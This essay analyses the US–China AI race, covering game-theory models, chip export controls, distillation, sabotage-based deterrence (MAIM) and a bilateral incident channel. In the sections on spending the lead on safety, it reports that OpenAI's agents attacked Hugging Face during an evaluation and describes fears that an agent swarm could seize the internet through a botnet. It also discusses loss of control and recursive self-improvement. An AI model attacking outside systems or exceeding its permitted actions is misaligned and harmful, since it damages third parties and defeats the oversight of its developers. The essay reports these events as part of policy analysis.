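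How high the risk has to be is the subject of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher. The alternative to racing in this model is that nobody builds superintelligence. If winning is worth $W$ and losing control of AI would cost $D$, the game becomes a stag hunt once the probability of losing control exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both estimated the chance of doom at 10% or more. One reader objected that a leader might value winning far more, since superintelligence could save him from dying of old age. The author doubted that government officials think that way. The objection still shows that the 10% figure is uncertain, because no one can measure $W$ or $D$.

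All these calculations assume that one racer is enough to create the full danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger depends on how far the leader has gone, so the leader's choice matters more. The paper models two companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$, which is less than 1. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced company's capability exceeds safety knowledge, and it becomes more likely as that gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

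Fudenberg and Koh compare all-out racing with "pacing", in which companies that are tied advance only as fast as safety improves. The outcome depends on $\lambda$, roughly the average rate of disaster in an all-out race.

| Disaster rate | Range if $g=0.5$, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | Stable strategy |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
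| $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Pacing |

If safety research speeds up to $g=0.9$, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing becomes possible at much lower levels of danger. A company then has less to gain by racing instead of keeping pace with safety.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slows down, lets its rival catch up and then has to race again earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. That small loss is enough to keep the leader racing if it expects no restraint in return. If the rival would also slow down once the two were level, waiting is worthwhile. It would be hard to persuade Washington to do this, because the leader has to give up its lead.

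Secrecy makes pacing harder. If companies can see each other's AI models only after release, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing holds only if that delay is short enough, while at high risk it holds however long the delay. Governments differ from the companies in the model because they care about more than profit and can fund faster safety research, whose speed the model treats as fixed. Still, the result gives both countries a reason to want early notice of what the other's laboratories have built.

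*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players take more unsafe steps when they fall behind. In the game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, two companies choose in each round between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and unsafe steps raise a company's risk of losing everything it has earned. Two players who always choose safely can expect 59 points each, and two who never do can expect 68 before the risk is counted, so both gain from unsafe play only if the risk is below about 13%. Only the player who takes unsafe steps bears that risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit both countries, and the stakes are tiny compared with a government's. But if the finding carries over, a growing American lead could make Chinese developers less careful.

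### The triple risk

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing would expose the United States to three separate dangers: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of AI.

At most one country can win the race, and it may not be the United States. The risk of losing is by itself a weak reason to hold back while a rival races, since holding back makes losing even more likely. It is a stronger reason not to start a race that the rival would not otherwise have joined, which Rendall and colleagues fear the United States is doing.

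The danger of war comes partly from the speed of automated forces, and a government that is losing ground might even let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Because AI is hard to count, both governments could also believe they would win. The gravest danger is a sudden shift in power. States have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and a government might do so again if it thought a rival's superintelligence could find its submarines or stop its missiles. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this, too. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extraordinarily risky. The researchers also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

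Loss of control is the new danger. Developers can build powerful AI faster if they ignore safety, so a race leaves less time and money for learning how to make AI systems serve human purposes. It also encourages secrecy, which makes joint research harder. When several developers are racing, the least careful one may decide the outcome for everybody. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That figure can't be used as the catastrophe risk in the models, because power-seeking AI might be caught or contained. Loss of control is still the strongest of the three arguments, since winning the race gives no protection against it.

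*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and governments know it, but then the rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The advantage also has to come from a sudden leap, because a rival could keep up with gradual progress, and people are most likely to lose control during a sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman call the result a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers mutual restraint and races only if it thinks the other will. This is a good argument against a dash for superintelligence, but it gives little reason not to seek a general lead in technology, which they treat as a different policy.

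Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States and China share methods for controlling AI, which requires little trust because each country would suffer from an accident in the other. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for the same reason during the Cold War. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, makes a distinction that fits this example. It treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The United States and China could be in both situations at once.

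### The best case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing in 2024. In a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he writes that a country a few months behind on AGI might be left behind permanently. He argues that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see this. In his view, a treaty would therefore be unstable, because breakout (a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limits) would be too tempting and too easy.

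Hunter Ash, another opponent of restraint whom the post quotes, adds that superintelligence is not comparable to nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without ever firing them, and its rival can always fire back. Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, and that a country that kept its promise not to build it would have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. The post answers that a 50% threshold assumes doom is only as bad as winning is good. This addresses Ash's threshold but not his worry about a secret project, because even in a stag hunt a country needs strong evidence that its rival is keeping its promise before it gives up its own means of protection.

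The advocates also care who wins. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues call this a reasonable fear. Someone who shares this fear will accept a considerable risk of catastrophe to keep China from winning. But China can make the same calculation. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed, which would alarm any government in Beijing. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

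Aschenbrenner's most attractive argument, a common one in Washington, is that a lead gives room for caution. He would have the United States use part of its lead to make AI safe, and negotiate from strength. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports him, since a leader can sometimes gain by pausing. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan requires China to stand by while the lead grows, and an American government willing to use the lead for safety. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. The lead also has to be long enough to be useful, and solving a serious safety problem would take up some of the current four to eight months.

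One argument for speed doesn't depend on who wins. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, asks whether the greatest danger lies in the race or in the uncertain period before AGI arrives. If uncertainty makes governments miscalculate, getting through that period quickly might be safer. This argument depends on AGI making the balance of power clearer, and Rendall and colleagues expect AGI to make it less clear. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster however fast AI develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

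### Whether China is racing

All these arguments assume that the two countries have the same goal. Kyle Chan thinks Chinese policymakers want AI for the whole economy rather than AGI, and described them for Brookings as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". In a 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, the technology analyst Selina Xu noted that the Chinese government's AI Plus plan never mentions AGI. She added that DeepSeek may have worked so hard on efficiency because it was short of chips.

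On the same podcast, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that a government with few advanced chips would hardly tell local officials across the country to use AI in hospitals and factories if it were planning a secret push to build AGI. He could not rule out a hidden data centre in western China, though Xu thought that intelligence agencies or Nvidia would notice chip smuggling on the scale needed to supply one.

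Some researchers think the idea of a race comes largely from Americans. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when officials fear falling behind. The US government has also allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which is inconsistent with a race.

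On Brookings' podcast, R. David Edelman, a former White House official, agreed that "race" is too simple a word. But he thinks talk of a race in the United States is mostly a justification for policies chosen on other grounds, while in China the competition has deeper political and economic roots. China's effort to do without foreign chips supports his view, but that is a race for self-sufficiency, which would be useful with or without superintelligence.

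Some signs suggest that China's aims are changing. On Sheehan's reading of his public statements, DeepSeek's founder has views similar to those of OpenAI's Sam Altman about AGI and the computing power it will take. The podcast's host, Tristan Harris, said that the authorities had begun to track DeepSeek employees and their passports, much as a state might track nuclear scientists. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. These signs are weaker evidence than a national plan with targets and funding, but they do make the aims China published in 2025 an unreliable guide to what it will want in 2028.

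A country that wrongly believes it is in a race can help start one. Harris recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when an official American report warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have had four. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap and, once elected, sped up the American build-up.

The invented example shows how this might happen with AI. Suppose that China values winning alone at 60 instead of 80, because it mainly wants AI for its factories. At a 30% risk it would get 42 by racing alone, which is less than the 47.5 from mutual restraint, so it would hold back if the United States did. The United States would still get 56 by racing alone, so it races. China then races too, because it can expect 28 from racing and only 14 from holding back. An American official who saw China speed up would probably conclude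 that it had been racing all along.

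## Relying on a lead or on the threat of sabotage

The United States and China could each try to protect itself without a treaty, which is attractive when they trust each other so little. Washington could use export controls to keep a lead large enough for American developers to slow down and still stay ahead. Alternatively, each government could threaten to sabotage the other's projects if they came close to superintelligence. Either policy works only if the rival reacts in a particular way.

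### How chip limits could lengthen the lag

American export controls are meant to keep compute scarce in China. With less compute, a Chinese developer has to train smaller models, try fewer ideas or wait, so it reaches each level of capability later than an American developer.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how much distillation narrows the American lead, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains its reasoning. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of it through distillation. That leaves them about 6.5 months behind,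 close to Epoch AI's average of seven.

Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so the lead should grow by a fixed amount whenever the American advantage doubles. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each one worth 3.25 months. If American developers have $R$ times as much compute, and Chinese developers win back a share $s$ of the lead by copying, the lag in months is roughly

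$$L = 3.25\,(1-s)\,\log_2 R.$$

| American advantage in compute | Lag if copying wins back half | Lag without copying |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 4.9 months | 9.8 months |
| 16 times (now) | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 32 times | 8.1 months | 16.3 months |
| 256 times | 13 months | 26 months |

The formula extrapolates further from IFP's two estimates than IFP does, and evidence on distillation is scarce. Still, by this formula, halving China's compute would add less than two months to the lag, while ending distillation would double it to 13 months. To achieve that through chips alone, the American compute advantage would have to grow from 16-fold to 256-fold.

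Distillation is only one channel of diffusion, the flow of knowledge from the leading developer to the follower, and ChinaTalk suspects that the others also help China. A follower can wait to buy training data and practice tasks until they sell for a fraction of what American laboratories paid. It can also read about techniques that others have already proved, or steal them. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without these channels.

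The lag doesn't by itself prove that the controls work, because Chinese developers are also short of money. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably own far fewer chips even in a free market. Critics of the controls point out that Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier despite them. Supporters reply that the models would otherwise have come closer still. In early 2025, when DeepSeek had come near American performance at lower cost, Amodei took the supporters' side in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* and argued that DeepSeek's progress made the controls more important. Nobody can know how those years would have gone without the controls, so a sudden change in the rules, like the one in November 2026, would be better evidence.

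### Rented, smuggled and licensed chips

Until then, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not lawfully buy at home. In January 2025, on ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of this new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

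On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that is about the computing power of 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. It is small compared with the clusters that train frontier models. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so a company can't stay under the limit by splitting its work between sites.

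The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. It took effect on 19 November, and a data centre that was already serving a Chinese company above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media use to choose what to show people, is exempt if the company files for the exemption. Suppliers must check who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre doesn't provide this information, BIS treats that as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping anything.

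A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet monthly reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates now needs licences as well, except for deals between approved companies. The rule also repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, along with its control on exporting model weights.

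How much all this lengthens the lag depends on the officials who review the applications. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule does not ban American chips in allied countries, and BIS will decide each case separately. IFP's estimate of a 16-fold American advantage already includes the chips that Chinese companies rent, so the advantage should grow if BIS refuses most licences. The forecast that Ahmed reported in late November, that the lag would grow to nine months, came too early to be evidence of the rule's effect.

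Smuggling is harder to measure. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that the administration had so far avoided tougher action against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. In November, Bessent said several agencies, including his Treasury Department, wanted to put a company called Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers to China. According to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why his department had not acted on a classified warning about Megaspeed in May. The suspicion remains unproven, but the dispute suggests that the law was not the main obstacle to acting against smuggling. Malaysia's trade minister has since said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would make large diversions easier to notice.

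The United States is restricting Chinese access to rented chips abroad, but Trump has been open to selling China some of the same chips, including the H200. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided the H200, and this reluctance has helped limit Chinese compute, as American export controls are meant to do. If Chinese developers bought enough H200s to double their compute, then by the formula the lag would fall from 6.5 months to about five.

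### Copying from American models

Developers often use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission. In February, Anthropic said Chinese developers had harvested answers from its Claude models in 16 million exchanges, and it attributed about 13 million of them to a company called MiniMax. In September, it accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks. These accusations come from a competitor that has lobbied for tighter controls, and the figures don't measure how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

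Anthropic and OpenAI have since made copying harder. Both now hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful material for training another model, and scan for customers who appear to be extracting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

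ChinaTalk gives reasons to doubt that this will be enough. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when they learned from the reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning also gives little protection in programming. When a model writes software, it edits files and runs tests, often on the customer's computer, where the customer can record every step. A Chinese developer can check the code by running it and then train on whatever works.

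So copying is hardest to stop in programming, the skill a model needs to carry out AI research or attack computer systems. To stop it completely, American companies would probably have to restrict who can use their best models, which would hurt ordinary customers and reduce their own revenue. The Trump administration has accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" theft but, as of September, had not imposed sanctions on any of them for distillation.

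### Spending the lead on safety

A lead helps prevent loss of control of AI only if whoever holds it uses the extra time to make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes doing so. He believes that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaves as badly as the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work with today's models could greatly reduce the danger. A slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, in his view, because models were too weak to show the problems that researchers need to study.

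Amodei wants companies to take the time to make each model safe, without halting training, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees to confirm that they have. Anthropic has committed to such evaluators. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of development, and democratic and authoritarian governments to coordinate as far as possible. Meanwhile, the democracies would keep their lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models against theft and stopping unauthorised distillation. In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

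The numbers make this combination difficult. Suppose American developers slow down and reach a dangerous level of capability a year later than they otherwise would. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep to their old schedule, they get there five months before the Americans. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how far the democracies can slow down alone. In an article on its aims for 2028, Anthropic argues that ending distillation and evasion of the chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as long as the delay Amodei wants. ChinaTalk estimates that even without any diffusion the lead would be 13 to 14 months, which is near the bottom of that range.

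In ChinaTalk's view, however, Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have fewer new American advances to copy. By the formula above, if American developers gave up half of their compute, their lead would shrink by only about 1.6 months, from 6.5 to 4.9. But they would gain little time for safety work, since halving a developer's compute delays it by only about three months.

ChinaTalk also considers having American companies finish their models but wait longer before releasing them. If copying American models saves Chinese developers about six months, delaying releases by an extra six months might hardly change the gap. Of the ways to use the lead, this one gives up the least of it, and it would give banks and software makers time to prepare for a new model's hacking skills. It would do less to prevent loss of control, because the companies would still run the models internally,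 and models can cause harm before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

A lead might also be useful in diplomacy. Bessent claims that the United States can talk to Beijing because it is ahead, and Anthropic similarly expects in its article that a longer lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. BIS says that it wrote the November rule at the direction of Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council, so the department that speaks for the United States in AI talks with China also shaped the newest restriction. The two presidents agreed on minimum guardrails on the day the rule took effect. This timing counts against the claim that any new control ends the talks, but it isn't evidence that controls caused the talks.

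Amodei has a commercial interest in this policy, because it would hold back cheaper Chinese competitors while Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public. But the policy would also oblige Anthropic to slow down, which would work against that interest. Bauschard (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Race to What?*. He agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model should outweigh factories, energy and allies. He adds that if AI does become powerful enough to outweigh them, there is little reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

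### China's response

Export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. A Chinese developer that can't count on American chips has to buy Huawei's even when they are worse, and the revenue helps Huawei improve them. Beijing adds to this effect by avoiding the H200. Huawei has also bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, which alarmed Washington into preparing a rival offer. For now, China's shortage of chipmaking equipment limits what Huawei can produce, so the controls probably do lengthen China's lag. Their effect should weaken as Chinese factories improve, and Washington will then have less to offer in exchange for safety commitments.

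China can also retaliate. It supplies the rare earths used in guided missiles, drones and other advanced products, and it guaranteed their supply in last year's trade truce in return for lower tariffs. Chan told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" for this reason, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Harsh enough controls could therefore slow data-centre construction in the United States as well as in China.

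Beijing's political objection is that controls are a way to keep China down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A state newspaper would probably say this about almost any American plan, but it is close to accurate about Amodei's aim, whatever one thinks of his reasons. He proposes that the United States keep a lead "as large as possible" and that China join in safety measures from behind.

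Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, makes a narrower complaint. He accepts that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound but thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The study did not test political leaders, who met in November despite the new rule. But their meeting is weak evidence that China would accept inspections or limits on its own models, because it would need to trust American intentions much more to do so.

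The United States could lose its lead through Chinese progress or through decisions made in Washington. In China, the first sign would be a developer matching new American models on private tests within a month or two of their release, especially if it had trained on Chinese chips and American companies were detecting less copying. In Washington, the sign would be BIS approving most licence applications after 17 February, which would mean the controls in the November rule are weaker than their text suggests.

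Failure in Washington would show sooner, because officials would cite the lead as a reason to hurry. Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". At least in public, he treats the lead as something to enlarge rather than as time to slow down. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and the White House accord of September encouraged other companies to take similar steps, but neither commits the government to slow down once the lead reaches a particular size. Without that commitment, the government could keep deciding that it needs a few more months' lead before it can be cautious, and it would continue to race without a safety policy.

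### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If the United States did get far ahead, China might try to sabotage its AI project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the premise that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. Each would probably threaten to sabotage the other's project, and if both expected this, neither would have much reason to try for dominance.

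The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, but the resemblance is limited. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a government has to act before its rival succeeds, based on what it believes the rival is about to build. A country can also start again after losing an AI project, unlike one that loses its cities.

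*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of escalating actions that a threatened government could take. The dangers in the last column follow from the nature of each action.

| Step | What the government does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable | The victim cannot tell spying from preparation for sabotage |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to spoil training, so that the model turns out worse | The victim blames a technical fault, or the wrong country |
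| Open cyberattack | Disables the cooling or electricity of data centres | Ordinary customers and nearby towns lose services too |
| Physical attack | Destroys data centres or their power supply | War between nuclear powers |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI | The conflict no longer has a natural limit |

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the lower steps to be enough in most cases. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, likewise treats strikes on chips and energy supplies as the most extreme measures governments might take. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence, if it worked, would slow both countries down and so avoid the dangers of racing.

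### Whether the threat could deter

The threat of sabotage can't deter a government from crossing a line if its rival can't tell when it has. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies two mistakes a rival could make: missing the signs that the other side is about to achieve dominance, and mistaking normal activity for a threat and launching an unnecessary attack. Investors made similar mistakes about DeepSeek. Most people had never heard of the company when it released a model in January 2025 that rivalled the best American ones. Many then wrongly concluded that China had caught up, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its value in a day. Intelligence services know more than investors, but they also have to judge unreleased models. ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate of the American lead because American companies often use their best models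 internally before releasing them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend making data centres more transparent to rivals. This would reduce both mistakes, but each government would have to let the other observe its data centres, so MAIM would need the cooperation it was supposed to do without. The alternative is spying, which each country will try to stop.

Deterrence also needs a red line that both governments recognise. *Refining MAIM* (2025) says this line must be a level of progress that others can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. The essay was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of disaster from superintelligence, in a series whose contributors speak only for themselves. It notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed in 2023 that countries agree to halt frontier development and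 be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. His plan would define the offence in a treaty, whereas under MAIM each government would have to guess what the other regarded as one.

The most obvious candidate for a red line is the point at which AI systems carry out AI research without people, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion. Events in 2026 suggest that this point would be hard to recognise. In September, Amodei wrote that AI's ability to build the next generation of AI was starting to drive progress across the industry, including at Anthropic. In November he proposed a legal speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. If American companies are already partway to the line, a Chinese official has to decide how much human involvement is enough to make the work acceptable, and then find out how much there is. No announcement or test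 marks the point at which a company crosses the line. Breaches of a limit on the size of training runs would be easier to detect, but a developer might get around the limit with better algorithms.

Analysts also disagree about whether anyone would believe the threat. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed MAIM for RAND soon after MAIM was published. A later essay by one of the three, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is blunter. It calls the idea useful and thought-provoking but says that the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could hit the necessary targets with anything short of nuclear weapons. A threat to start a nuclear war over a training run is hard to believe, and carrying it out would be worse than most of the outcomes it was supposed to prevent.

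This objection is convincing for physical attacks and weaker for hacking. The malware that American officials say China has placed in American infrastructure suggests that Beijing could at least try to cut the power to data centres. That makes MAIM more credible, but such malware is also one of the clearest signs of a less healthy relationship and a rising risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Developers have good reasons to strengthen their cyber defences anyway, because the same defences keep out criminals and thieves.

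The effects of successful sabotage may not last. A developer loses time and money when a training run is spoiled, but its staff still know how to repeat it. A government would have to keep attacking a rival that was better prepared each time, or destroy enough chips to cripple the rival's whole AI industry. Neither approach would remove an open-weight model that people had already copied around the world. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM also assumes superintelligence leads to world domination. A leader who doubts this has little reason to take the risks of attacking a rival, while one who believes it may decide that another attempt to build superintelligence is worth the danger of being sabotaged.

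Finally, MAIM is stable only if a country that loses a project accepts the loss or, at most, sabotages one of its rival's projects in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance and that developers build data centres far from cities, so that even a physical attack would kill few people. Distance would help, but many data centres run AI for hospitals, banks and armed forces as well as for research. A president whose country had just lost those services might not regard the attack as limited. The victim of covert sabotage might not know whom to blame, or even whether it had been attacked, since training runs also fail by accident.

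Today MAIM would restrain the United States more than China, because most high-end AI compute is in the United States or controlled by American cloud companies, and American developers are closer to any red line. China might like that, but MAIM would require the United States to leave its most valuable projects open to Chinese attack. An American government that wants the largest possible lead would be more likely to protect them.

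Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the impulse to sabotage exists whether or not anybody adopts MAIM as a policy. They argue that stabilising measures can only make it less dangerous, and that critics have to compare deterrence with the other ways threatened governments would behave. This is a persuasive warning, and it supports Katzke and Futerman's case against a dash. But it is a less persuasive reason to rely on sabotage for safety, because the proposed remedies would work only if the two governments agreed on what they were forbidding and let each other check it, and by then they would be close to negotiating limits.

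Mueller, one of the RAND critics, later helped develop the AGI Rideout strategy, which relies on resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their approach conflicts with MAIM, because the threat of sabotage cannot deter a project that can survive it. A country that feels secure may be less tempted to strike first, but its resilience could also protect a secret rush to superintelligence. Which effect is stronger depends on how well each government can defend itself against the other's AI, which nobody knows yet.

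The first sign that MAIM was failing would probably be small and ambiguous. A developer might find foreign software in its cooling controls, or lose a training run for no clear reason, and its government would have to decide within days whether the cause was espionage, sabotage or a fault. Another bad sign would be a leading developer suddenly moving its work underground, cutting outside contacts and publishing nothing, since its rival would have to assume the worst. A long period without visible attacks would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the threat was working, that nobody had yet come close to provoking sabotage, or that sabotage was going undetected.

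## Setting up an incident channel and minimum guardrails

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in a hospital's computers has to work out whether it is an attack or an accident. The easiest way to find out is to ask the other government, provided someone answers and the answer is believable. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents and asking about them. In November, their presidents also spoke of guardrails, meaning limited rules on dangerous uses or practices that both countries would follow while continuing to compete. Both ideas would require much less of the two governments than a treaty, but most of the details are still missing.

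### What each side has put in writing

Biden and Xi discussed AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and both governments wrote in their summaries that they would hold official talks on it. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where the Americans complained of Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese of American restrictions, but they issued no joint statement. In Lima six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this rule, still the most precise one on AI that they share, in their written accounts.

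The Geneva talks had no second round. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to start talking again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Trade negotiators then discussed AI in New York on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent. The official account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials in New York discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

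The written commitments came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both texts establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

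The two governments also gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on a name for the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. This difference is harmless, but the two governments would find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident.

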